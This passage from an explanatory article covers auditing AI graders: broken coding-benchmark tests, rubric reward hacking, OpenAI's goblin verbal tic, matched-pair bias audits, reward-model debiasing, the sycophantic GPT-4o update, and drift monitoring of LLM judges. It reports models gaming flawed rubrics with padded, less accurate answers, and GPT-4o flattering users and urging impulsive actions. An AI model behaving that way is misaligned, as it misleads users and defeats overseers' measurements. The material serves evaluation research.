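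These tests were too strict from the start, but that mattered little while models failed most of the problems. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score 83.6%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, so bad tests may have accounted for much of the remaining difference between the leading models.

GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it knew of the parameter from the software's release notes. When a test depends on the details of an old fix, a model that saw the fix in its training data has an advantage over one that relies on programming skill alone.

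OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation a few months later. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while human engineers put the number at 249 (34.1%). These percentages are not comparable with the 59.4%, because this audit started from every public task and the earlier figure came only from tasks that models failed.

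Some of the broken tasks make models look better than they are. The engineers judged that the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks was tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80% of all tasks must pass at least a third of the broken ones.

OpenAI says the tests are overly strict because programmers wrote them to confirm a specific change, not to define what every correct solution must do. OpenAI has a stake in this, since its own models are among those that fail, but Aggarwal and Hu (2026) get broadly similar results in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*. They had two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, look for tests that would reject a reasonable fix, and counted a task only if both found a problem. This flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified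 and 35% of SWE-bench Pro. The top 30 entries on the Verified leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

Flagged tasks might simply be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the tests and reran 2,186 rejected fixes. This time 61% passed, though some may be wrong, because loosening a test can also let bad fixes through. When the researchers had the tests loosened for tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% of the rejected fixes passed. Counting every fix that passed the looser tests would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each of the top 30 entries, so the gap between two entries could change by as much as 27 tasks, or 5.4 percentage points.

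Replacing tests with a written rubric helps in some cases. In one task, a date-entry widget must not crash when somebody submits an enormous year. The test requires the exact output "0-0-0", which the bug report never mentions. The rubric in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) gives full marks to nine fixes that stop the crash but return something else. For another task, though, some of the rubric's criteria require the method used in the original fix. A rubric writer who works from a single reference answer can easily make the same mistake as a test writer.

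Adding more tests can make the problem worse. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) discusses SWE-ABS, which adds tests to catch wrong fixes that existing tests miss. Its developers found that in 53 of the 500 Verified tasks, their new tests depended on particular behaviour of the original fix, and they had to revise or remove them. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, recommends testing for properties that should hold across many possible solutions. Such tests should last longer, but someone has to identify those properties.

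### When a rubric leaves something out

A rubric can reward worse answers even when all its criteria are sensible. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons. In a verifier failure, the LLM judge awards points for criteria that the answer doesn't meet. In a rubric-design limitation, the judge applies the rubric correctly, but the rubric omits something important.

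To tell them apart, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. In some runs the judge was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap but makes many mistakes, and in others it was the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, scored the same answers with the same rubrics but played no part in training. Any gap between the judge's scores and the panel's therefore comes from the judge, not from the rubric.

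At regular intervals, the researchers looked at which criteria the judge had begun to credit since the previous check. They then calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

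As a grader, GPT-4o-mini most often erred by giving credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. It also accepted answers that mentioned the right topic without making the required claim. Neither GPT-4o-mini nor the rubrics changed during training, but its grading became less reliable because training kept producing more answers that it misjudged. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini as grader improved for 200 steps, then lost a quarter of that gain by step 450.

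GPT-4o-mini's own scores didn't reveal this, as they were still rising at or near the end of training. The researchers found a sign that doesn't need a panel. They had the trained model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. In every run, this difference was smallest within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score.

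A more accurate judge did not make up for what the rubrics left out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's medical answers with those it gave after training with GPT-OSS-120B. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged quality without a rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Their ratings on a 7-point scale show what had happened:

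| Quality, judged without the rubric | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to criteria that an answer could meet by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting. Only 8.6% went to criteria that required a claim to be true or something to be absent. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the others that it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. These weights gave little reward for being careful. Meeting more inclusion criteria added about 13 points out of 100 to the model's score, while failing all the others would have lowered it by only about 4.

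Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. Version 2 of the shop's rubric dropped the points for apologies and lists, but it still doesn't penalize excessive length. A chatbot could answer in the first sentence, cover the policy correctly, continue for three pages and still get 9 out of 9.

The rubrics in the experiment were not old. They may have worked well enough on the original model's shorter answers, which had less padding to penalise. During training, the answers grew much longer and contained more false claims, so the missing penalties began to matter. A rubric written for one generation of models could fail on the next in the same way.

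All of these quality ratings come from language models, which may share blind spots. But LLM judges usually favor longer answers, so a preference for the shorter ones is harder to dismiss as bias. The researchers ran each training configuration only once, and the link between the rubrics' weights and the decline in quality is a correlation. They did not test whether adding penalties, or updating the rubrics during training, would have prevented the decline.

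An incomplete rubric may do less damage than one that rewards the wrong thing. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, cites an experiment in which reversing the rubrics cut scores from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving them incomplete lowered scores only gradually. OpenAI's old rule against adding anything to a refusal is closer to a reversed criterion than a missing one, because it penalises behaviour the company now wants.

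## How can you find out what a grader actually rewards?

In *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026), OpenAI traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins to GPT-5.1. After that model launched in November 2025, "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI compared outputs that contained the words with outputs that didn't, and identified one of the training rewards as the cause.

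Mentions of the creatures became even more frequent with GPT-5.4, so OpenAI looked at where they came from. ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model, and one, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or nearly 80 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI argues that the mentions would have been spread more evenly if the models had simply picked up an internet fashion.

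OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach the model this personality, with a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. With help from the coding agent Codex, its researchers compared outputs from training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither, and checked which the rewards favoured. The Nerdy reward stood out immediately, tending to score the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

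That figure counts datasets, so it doesn't show how much the word "goblin" raised the reward, or whether the word itself raised it at all. An output that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. The comparison was good enough to identify the reward as responsible, but isolating the word's effect would require pairs of outputs that differ only in that word.

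Only responses written under the Nerdy instructions earned the reward, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in responses written without those instructions. The same parameters produce both kinds of response, so a habit learned in one setting can easily appear in another. OpenAI then made the problem worse by using some of the model's responses, including some that mentioned goblins, as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A model trained to imitate them would mention goblins more often, and those responses could end up in the next set of examples. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

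OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt not to mention them. A developer who replaces a faulty grader may therefore also have to clean up the data that the old one helped to produce.

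This is OpenAI's own account, and it leaves out the size of the reward and the number of datasets. Being outdated was also only part of the grader's problem. The reward was faulty from the start, since it rewarded creatures too much even while OpenAI wanted a playful style. It became outdated only when OpenAI retired the personality it was meant to encourage.

### Comparing matched pairs

A more careful version of this comparison works for any style feature and any grader, because it needs only the grader's scores or choices. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, set it out in full. It has four steps:

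1. Choose a style feature, such as bulleted lists, and define it well enough that someone could add it to an answer or take it out.
2. Build matched pairs, which are two versions of the same answer, one with more of the feature than the other.
3. Have the grader score both versions, and count how often it prefers the one with the feature. This is the skew rate.
4. Have people choose between the same two versions, and count how often the grader disagrees with them. This is the miscalibration rate.

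The second step is hard because a language model that adds a list to an answer will probably change some of the wording too, which may also affect the grader's score. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore have the language model rewrite the answer twice. The first rewrite adds the feature, and the second removes it from the result. They then compare the two rewrites and leave out the original. Since the language model wrote both versions, its stylistic tendencies should roughly cancel out.

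Suppose the shop wants to know whether its grader overrates lists. It takes 20 customer questions and prepares two answers to each, with the same content, one as a bulleted list and one in plain prose. Three customers look at each pair, and the majority decides. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| | Grader prefers the list | Grader prefers the prose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer the list | 5 | 1 | 6 |
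| People prefer the prose | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| **Total** | **16** | **4** | **20** |

The grader chose the list in 16 of 20 pairs, a skew rate of 80%, while people preferred the list in only 30% of pairs. The grader disagreed with people on 12 pairs, a miscalibration rate of 60%. In 11 of those 12, the grader chose the list and people preferred the other response.

Twenty pairs are too few for a precise figure. The true skew rate could be anywhere from 56% to 94%, while the same rate in 100 pairs would narrow the range to about 71–87%. The shop also can't yet say its grader is outdated, because the grader may have overrated lists from the beginning. Only old labels would show whether customers once agreed with it. If the grader uses a rubric, the shop can at least see which criterion made the difference in each pair.

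The skew rate can mislead you if you don't also check which version people chose in each pair. Suppose a second grader prefers the list in six pairs, the same number as people do, but none of the six that people do. Its skew rate matches theirs, yet it disagrees with them in 12 pairs, as many as the first grader. A high skew rate can also be reasonable. The models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred the version with a list or similar structure 89.5% of the time, but people preferred it about as often, and the reward models disagreed with the majority in only about 15% of these pairs. For these questions and judges, a strong preference for lists was up to date in 2025.

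Bharadwaj and colleagues tested how four reward models and three LLM judges respond to length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and compared their choices with human choices on 100 pairs of responses per feature. The reward models disagreed with people more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. The LLM judges preferred the flattering version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about 50%. Across all five features, the models went against the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

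Some of that disagreement comes from the crowdworkers. Three of them may split on a close pair, and another three might decide it the other way, so even an excellent grader would not reach zero disagreement. It would help to know how often a second panel disagrees with the first. A feature may also get more attention when it is the only difference between two answers than it does in ordinary use. All the questions were single requests in English, so the results may not hold for long conversations, where flattery could matter more.

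An audit may also find a bias in the opposite direction from the one expected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths questions, each with a wrong answer (averaging 184 words), a concise correct answer (171 words) and a wordy correct answer (477 words). A grader that ignores length should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or wordy. The oldest model preferred the correct answer more often when it was wordy, which is the familiar bias. Several newer models preferred it less often when it was wordy, so they could score a long correct answer below a short wrong one. Their developers had chosen the training data to remove the preference for length and had apparently overcorrected. If a team switched from the oldest model to one of these but kept its penalty for long answers,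 the penalty would make the new bias worse.

The five models were also biased against expressions of doubt. Their accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average when a correct answer began with one, and all five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged. A model trained on such scores would learn to sound confident.

The first step, choosing the feature, depends on what the auditor thinks of. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tries to reduce this guesswork by extracting candidate features from feedback on altered answers. The six it arrives at are more specific than "length" or "confidence", and include redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and numbers attached to uncertainty.

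### Rewrites that should change nothing

Collecting new human choices is the expensive part of a matched-pair audit. An auditor can avoid it by altering answers in ways that shouldn't affect which one is better. If the grader then prefers a different answer, it was relying on something irrelevant.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 alterations to RewardBench, a standard test in which each question comes with a better and a worse answer. Most of the alterations change both answers in the same way, for example by paraphrasing them or adding typing errors, extra quotation marks or spaces around the punctuation. The better answer should still be the better one, so the pairs don't need new labels. Ten of the top reward models on RewardBench were consistently less accurate on the altered questions, in many cases falling below 50%.

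In RewardBench, every correct maths solution puts its final result in a LaTeX box, and every incorrect one puts it under the heading "Answer". Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics. The reward models' accuracy could then drop from over 95% to 73%. They had partly been using the box as a sign of a correct solution, so they could become less accurate when newer language models presented their results differently.

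The ranking of the graders also changed. Seven of the ten reward models score each answer separately. Among those seven, the model that was most accurate on the original questions lost its lead under 18 of the 28 alterations. A developer who picks a reward model by its benchmark score may therefore pick the wrong one.

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to resist such changes. They had a language model paraphrase each answer in the training data, and added a second term to the usual training loss:

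loss = (r(A) − s)² + α × (r(A) − r(A′))²

Here s is the human rating of answer A, A′ is the paraphrase, and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term penalises scores that are far from the human rating, and the second penalises any difference between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase. On RewardBench's harder chat questions, the alterations lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy by 16.6 percentage points, and lowered the accuracy of the model trained this way by 8.7. Training on paraphrases also helped with quite different kinds of alteration. However, the model trained this way was less accurate on the unaltered questions, scoring 66.4% compared with the ordinary model's 70.6%.

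These tests measure only consistency. A grader that always overrates lists will still overrate them after a paraphrase or a few typing errors, as long as the lists remain, so it could pass every test in reWordBench and still be badly outdated. Wu and colleagues also checked only a small number of the language model's paraphrases by hand, so some may have changed the original meaning.

### Real answers where style and preference conflict

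Rewritten answers are artificial, so a grader should also be tested on real answers where people chose against the style it is likely to favour. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) built such a test from a public collection of about 140,000 human preferences from Arena. They kept 1,000 pairs in which the voter chose the shorter answer over one that was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. They excluded code, longer conversations and languages other than English.

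Five reward models agreed with the voters in 32.8% of these pairs on average. Agreement ranged from 20.3% to 50.7%, so even the best model did about as well as chance.

These scores look worse than they are because of how the pairs were selected. The voter preferred the shorter answer in every pair, so a grader that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%. Longer answers are often better, and a grader that gave length sensible weight could score below 50% here. The low scores show that most of these reward models lean towards long, formatted answers, but not that they lean further than people do. Testing that would also require pairs in which voters chose the longer answer.

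A change in taste doesn't explain very well why the five reward models disagreed with the voters. The collection of votes appeared in 2025, later than most of the models, but the newest model agreed with the voters in only 22.9% of pairs, the second-lowest score. That model is also the smallest.

### Turning a reward model into a rubric

All these tests start from a feature that somebody already suspects. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried to get a more general description by translating a reward model into a rubric that people can read. Their method, ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization), searches for a rubric that leads an LLM judge to make the same choices as the reward model.

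A reward model's two scores imply a probability that answer A beats answer B. An LLM judge with a rubric gives such a probability too. ARGO looks for the rubric that minimises the average of

KL(reward model's probability, judge's probability)

over many pairs of answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. If the reward model gives A an 80% chance, a rubric that leads the judge to 75% costs about 0.007, while one that leads it to 20% costs about 0.83.

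The search uses reinforcement learning. A language model writes a batch of rubrics. The judge applies each one to the pairs, and the rubric is scored on how well the judge's choices match the reward model's. Training then makes the language model more likely to write rubrics like the high-scoring ones, and its prompt for the next round includes feedback on what worked.

Sodhi and colleagues applied this to two reward models. One had learned from the choices of a general population similar to ChatGPT's users (Population A), the other from experts who knew OpenAI's policies better (Population B). The resulting rubrics differ in ways that the scores alone would never reveal:

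| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Concrete results count for a lot, even with minor mistakes | Invented details lose points |
| The user's premise | Accepts it | Prefers a targeted question when something is unclear |
| Tone | Confident and affirming | Natural, without excessive validation |
| Extras | Welcomes unrequested suggestions when they seem relevant | Penalises menus of options and tips that crowd out the answer |
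| Refusals | May penalise excessive caution | Prefers fewer than 60 words, without too much apology |

A developer can compare lines like these with current policy. The preference for very short refusals may conflict with OpenAI's 2025 helpfulness rubric, which gives more credit to refusals that offer concrete alternatives. The rubric for Population A points to a more serious risk. If a reward model scores confident, concrete answers above correct ones, training on it could produce a model that makes things up convincingly.

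Some of the difference between the columns may come from the material rather than the people. The two groups saw different prompts and answers, which can itself change the rubric. The same caution would apply to running ARGO on an old and a new reward model to see how taste had changed.

Sodhi and colleagues also ran ARGO on a reward model for the look of web pages. The rubric ARGO found ranked content, layout and typography above functionality. In one comparison, the reward model had preferred the more attractive page even though some of that page's buttons were broken.

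But the description is incomplete. In their main results, Sodhi and colleagues define accuracy as agreement with the reward model, and for Population A the rubrics reached about 76% on pairs held back from training. Rubrics that ARGO fitted directly to the users' choices reached only about 64% accuracy. The researchers think this is because the reward model smooths out inconsistencies in individual choices. That makes it easier to describe, but smoother scores are not necessarily closer to what people want.

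A rubric found this way may also leave out a bias that the judge shares with the reward model. If the judge already prefers long answers, the rubric can match the reward model's choices without mentioning length. A rubric line such as "prefers a confident tone" is only a guess about what drives the scores until someone tests it with matched pairs.

Sodhi and colleagues also note that ARGO produces one rubric for a whole domain, which is too coarse if a sales report and a legal document call for different things. They say they have not yet tested whether deleting an unwanted line from the rubric and training a model on the edited version would remove the behaviour, though this is what a developer would most like to do.

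### Removing a bias without retraining

Once an audit has found a bias, the developer can correct the reward model fairly well for some features without collecting new data and training it again. The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount from the score for every character in the answer. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tried it on FsfairX, one of the reward models Zhang and colleagues had tested. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 59.6% on pairs where the worse answer was more stylish, but fell from 88.4% to 82.4% on pairs where the better answer was.

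Fein and colleagues correct the reward model's internal representation instead. Before a reward model gives a score, it turns the answer into a long list of numbers, h, and a final layer computes the score from that list. Fein and colleagues average h over wordy correct answers, average it over concise ones, and take the difference. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction p that roughly represents wordiness. They then remove whatever part of h lies along it:

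h′ = h − (p · h)p

Two answers that differ only along p now get the same score. In the oldest reward model, the correlation between an answer's length and its score dropped from 0.61 to 0.07. The five models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer edition of the benchmark, fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same approach reduced the penalty for expressing doubt and, in three of the models, the effect of an answer's position in a list of options.

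The correction did not work for flattery. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then preferred the wrong answer in 24–63% of cases. Removing a "user agreement" direction made the models agree less with users who were wrong, but it also made them agree less with users who were right, or caused other problems. The reward models also slightly favoured or penalised answers that resembled the writing of particular language models, and Fein and colleagues say a simple correction can't remove this bias either.

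BiasReducer changes only the weights of the final layer. Liu and colleagues prepare separate corrections for seven features, including length, formatting, confidence and flattery. For a new set of answers, the method chooses which corrections to apply using only the answers and their scores, not human labels. On the 1,000 Arena pairs, this removed much of the bias towards long answers and raised average agreement with the voters from 32.8% to 50.8%, which is no better than chance.

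The correction's effect on trained models is more encouraging. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with the original and corrected versions of one reward model. The average answer grew from 274 to 331 words with the original, but only to 285 with the corrected version. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the answers 4.29 out of 10 with the original and 4.53 with the corrected version. With Llama 3.2 3B, the corrected reward model also led to shorter answers, and quality was practically the same.

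Shinoda and colleagues' own, gentler method finds the neurons whose activity tracks length, bold text, exclamation marks and two other features, and holds them at their median values. This affects fewer than 2% of the neurons and has little effect on overall accuracy. On RM-Bench, which Wang and colleagues had also used, the accuracy of one reward model rose from 68.0% to 68.6%, and that of FsfairX fell from 71.3% to 71.2%.

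A correction can also make a grader worse at judging a feature it already judged much as people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on pairs in which the version with the unwanted feature always lost. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. But for lists, which people liked about as much as the reward models did, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The skew rate alone would have made lists look like the worst problem, which is a good reason to collect human choices before correcting anything.

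### The tests that missed GPT-4o's flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests the model had passed.

The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and several other changes, each beneficial-looking alone, had together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. An audit that looked only for outdated preferences would not have caught this fault, because it came from a new signal.

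Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gave it to a small share of them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. None of the evaluations required for a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the new version.

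The A/B test was also a weak check on this reward because it partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same signal the new reward came from. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would probably do well on that measure. The expert testers weren't relying on that feedback or on a list of known biases, which may be why they noticed something.

OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. But a sycophancy test would not have revealed the goblins. OpenAI first counted those because a safety researcher had run into a few and asked to include them in a check of the model's verbal tics.

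## When scores change, has the model changed or the grader?

An audit examines a grader at one moment, but developers may also use an LLM judge to score real conversations continuously after a chatbot's release. If the average score falls, the chatbot may have got worse or the judge may have become stricter, and the average alone can't show which.

Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, give a formula that makes the problem clear. If a judge marks each conversation as a failure or a success, then on average

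share marked as failures = F + (T − F) × p

Here p is the true share of failures, T is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and F is the share of good conversations that it wrongly marks as failures.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop's judge catches 70% of failures and wrongly flags 15% of good conversations. If 20% of conversations fail, the judge will flag 26% of all conversations. One month it flags 36%. The true failure rate may have risen to 38%, or the chatbot may be as good as before and the judge stricter, now catching 80% of failures and wrongly flagging 25% of good conversations. If the shop guesses wrong, it will withdraw a working chatbot or keep a faulty one.

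### Hosted judges can change without notice

A team that runs a judge on its own machines can keep the weights and settings fixed. When another company hosts the judge, that company controls the weights, hidden instructions, safety filters and serving software, and can change any of them under the same model name. For example, OpenAI's 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users without changing the model's name.

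Dated model names, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, are meant to keep the model fixed. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent one prompt to six OpenAI model names, 11,600 times each over two months, with the same settings every time. Each response included a code that OpenAI says identifies the configuration behind it. The four dated names each returned between 37 and 163 different codes. This doesn't prove that the models behaved differently, because OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the code means. OpenAI has since deprecated the field.

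Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured outputs instead. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints (each is one model served by one provider). They recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible first tokens (words or parts of words) of its reply. These probabilities vary a little between identical requests, so the researchers compared averages over neighbouring 24-hour periods and flagged only large jumps.

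They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or a little under one per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because their weights are public. They found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. One of those was gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which returned 129 different codes in Ristea and Mavroudis's later test. A new code may well leave a model's behaviour unchanged, then. With this method, the researchers can't tell new weights from new serving software, and none of the providers they contacted confirmed a change.

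Checks like this need no human labels, and Chauvin and colleagues estimate that they cost about 14 cents a year for an endpoint with GPT-4.1's prices. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares samples of a model's output on a fixed set of prompts. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, repeated test items revealed within hours that a provider had restricted access to one of the judges. But a change in how a model continues the letter "x" may not affect how it scores a reply about returns, so a team has to look at the scores to find out whether it does.

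### Re-scoring a fixed set of answers

Li's June 2026 paper, a single-author preprint, sets out a way to do this while the judge is in use:

1. Before monitoring starts, set aside some answers that people have scored. This is the anchor set, and neither the answers nor the human scores will change.
2. Have the judge score every anchor, and record the average gap between its scores and the human ones. This is the baseline.
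3. During monitoring, pick an anchor at random at regular intervals and have the current judge score it again.
4. Turn each new gap into evidence for or against a change in the judge, and raise an alarm when the evidence passes a threshold.
5. Run a separate monitor on live conversations that raises its own alarm when scores drop, and compare the timing of the two alarms.

If the chatbot gets worse, the live scores fall but the anchors stay the same, so a lasting shift in the average gap on the anchors must come from the judge.

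All scores run from 0 to 1, and Li rescales the gap to the same range:

gap = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

A gap of 0.5 means that the judge and the human gave the same score, and a lower gap means that the judge was harsher. Each time the judge re-scores an anchor, the method calculates

e = 1 + λ × (baseline gap − observed gap)

and multiplies a running total by e. The total works like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and keeps betting that the judge has become harsher. The size of the bet is λ, which depends only on earlier gaps. When the judge scores an anchor more harshly than the baseline, the total grows, and when it scores one more leniently, the total shrinks. A second total, with the sign reversed, bets that the judge has become more lenient.

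A judge that scores R qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, has 2R of these totals. The alarm goes off when any of them reaches

2R / α

where α is the highest acceptable probability of ever raising a false alarm.

This threshold works because the bets are fair if the judge hasn't changed. The observed gap then equals the baseline on average, so e averages 1 and no choice of λ can be expected to make money. By Ville's inequality, a series of fair bets has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 200. With ten totals, the chance that any of them ever reaches the threshold is at most 10 in 200, or 5%. This limit holds no matter how often a team checks the totals, even after every anchor.

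Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge scores five qualities and the shop accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The threshold is 2 × 5 / 0.05 = 200. The baseline gap for helpfulness is 0.50, and after an update every observed gap is 0.42. Because the formula halves differences, this means that the judge has become 0.16 harsher on the 0–1 scale. With λ = 1.5,

e = 1 + 1.5 × (0.50 − 0.42) = 1.12

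Each anchor multiplies the total by 1.12. The total is about 184 after 46 anchors and about 206 after 47, which sets off the alarm. If the judge re-scores one anchor for every ten live items, the alarm goes off after about 470 live items.

Real gaps vary, which delays the alarm. If half the gaps were 0.22 and half 0.62, the average would still be 0.42, but the alarm would take nearly 70 anchors. This is because a total that rises by 42% and then falls by 18% ends up only 16% higher, while two rises of 12% add 25%.

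A harsher judge also lowers the scores of live conversations, so the live monitor may raise its alarm first. Li therefore adds a guard window of W items, during which the anchors can still catch up:

| Alarms | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Neither goes off | None |
| The anchor alarm goes off before the live alarm, without it, or no more than W items after it | Judge |
| The live alarm goes off and the anchor alarm doesn't follow within W items | System |

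"System" here means the chatbot. A verdict of "judge" means that nobody should trust the live alarm until the judge is fixed. The chatbot may have changed too.

### What Li's tests found

Li tested the method on assistant answers and on summaries of online posts, both from public datasets with human ratings. Each run had 1,200 items, with a change after the first 300. The original judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which re-scored one of 200 anchors after every fifth item.

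In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced the original judge. Its scores were slightly higher, by an average of at most 0.07 on any quality. The anchors revealed the change in 60 of 60 runs on assistant answers, typically about 500 items after it happened, and in 50 of 60 runs on summaries. With only 50 anchors, re-scored a quarter as often, they revealed it in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. The method never attributed this change to the chatbot, but it could hardly have done so, because the live monitor reacts only to falling scores.

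In a harder test, Li told the original judge to choose the lower score whenever it was unsure between two, which made live scores fall as if the chatbot had got worse. The method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on assistant answers with a guard window of 300 items, and in 91 with a window of 50. In half of these runs the chatbot had got worse too, and "judge" still counted as the correct verdict. For summaries, Li claims 240 correct verdicts out of 240, but the paper's table shows only 120 runs with the 300-item window, all of them correct.

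Li compared the betting method with an ordinary significance test, the z-test, repeated on recent gaps after every new anchor. Each z-test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and these chances add up over hundreds of tests. When nothing had changed, the repeated z-test raised false alarms in 75% of runs on assistant answers and 67% of runs on summaries, compared with about 3% for the betting method.

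With a 50-item window, the method costs about 0.64 times as much as having the strong judge score everything, because a cheap judge scores all live items and the strong judge scores only a sample. With the 300-item window that gave 110 correct verdicts, it cost 0.68 to 0.71 times as much on assistant answers.

Li collected the judges' scores once and replayed them in different random orders, so the 60 runs on a dataset test only one version change. The method also missed real declines in the chatbot. When only the chatbot had got worse, it gave the verdict "none" in 17 of 60 runs on assistant answers.

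### An outdated judge passes

Anchors have a more basic problem. They hold the judge to the old standard, so a judge that has become outdated passes the test.

The formula shows why. The baseline gap and the observed gap both subtract the same human scores, so on average those scores cancel:

observed gap − baseline gap = (judge's score now − judge's score at the start) / 2

The test compares the judge's current scores with its earlier ones. Suppose the shop set up its anchors when managers still liked apologies and lists. If the judge never changes, it will keep giving those answers the same scores, and the alarm should not go off even if every customer now hates lists. A judge that was bad from the start would also pass if its scores stayed the same.

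The alarm may go off when the shop corrects its judge. Moving from version 1 of the rubric to version 2 lowered the old-style answer's score from 0.80 to 0.56. If most of the anchors were old-style answers, the method would correctly report that the judge had changed, even though the shop intended the change. With equal numbers of old-style and direct answers like the two in the example, the average would move only from 0.75 to 0.78, even though the judge had reversed its preference.

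Li acknowledges that human labels can become outdated and recommends re-labelling the anchors from time to time. But if the shop re-labels them and then just calculates a new baseline, that baseline includes the judge's disagreement with people, so monitoring won't flag it. The shop has to examine the disagreement before it resets the baseline.

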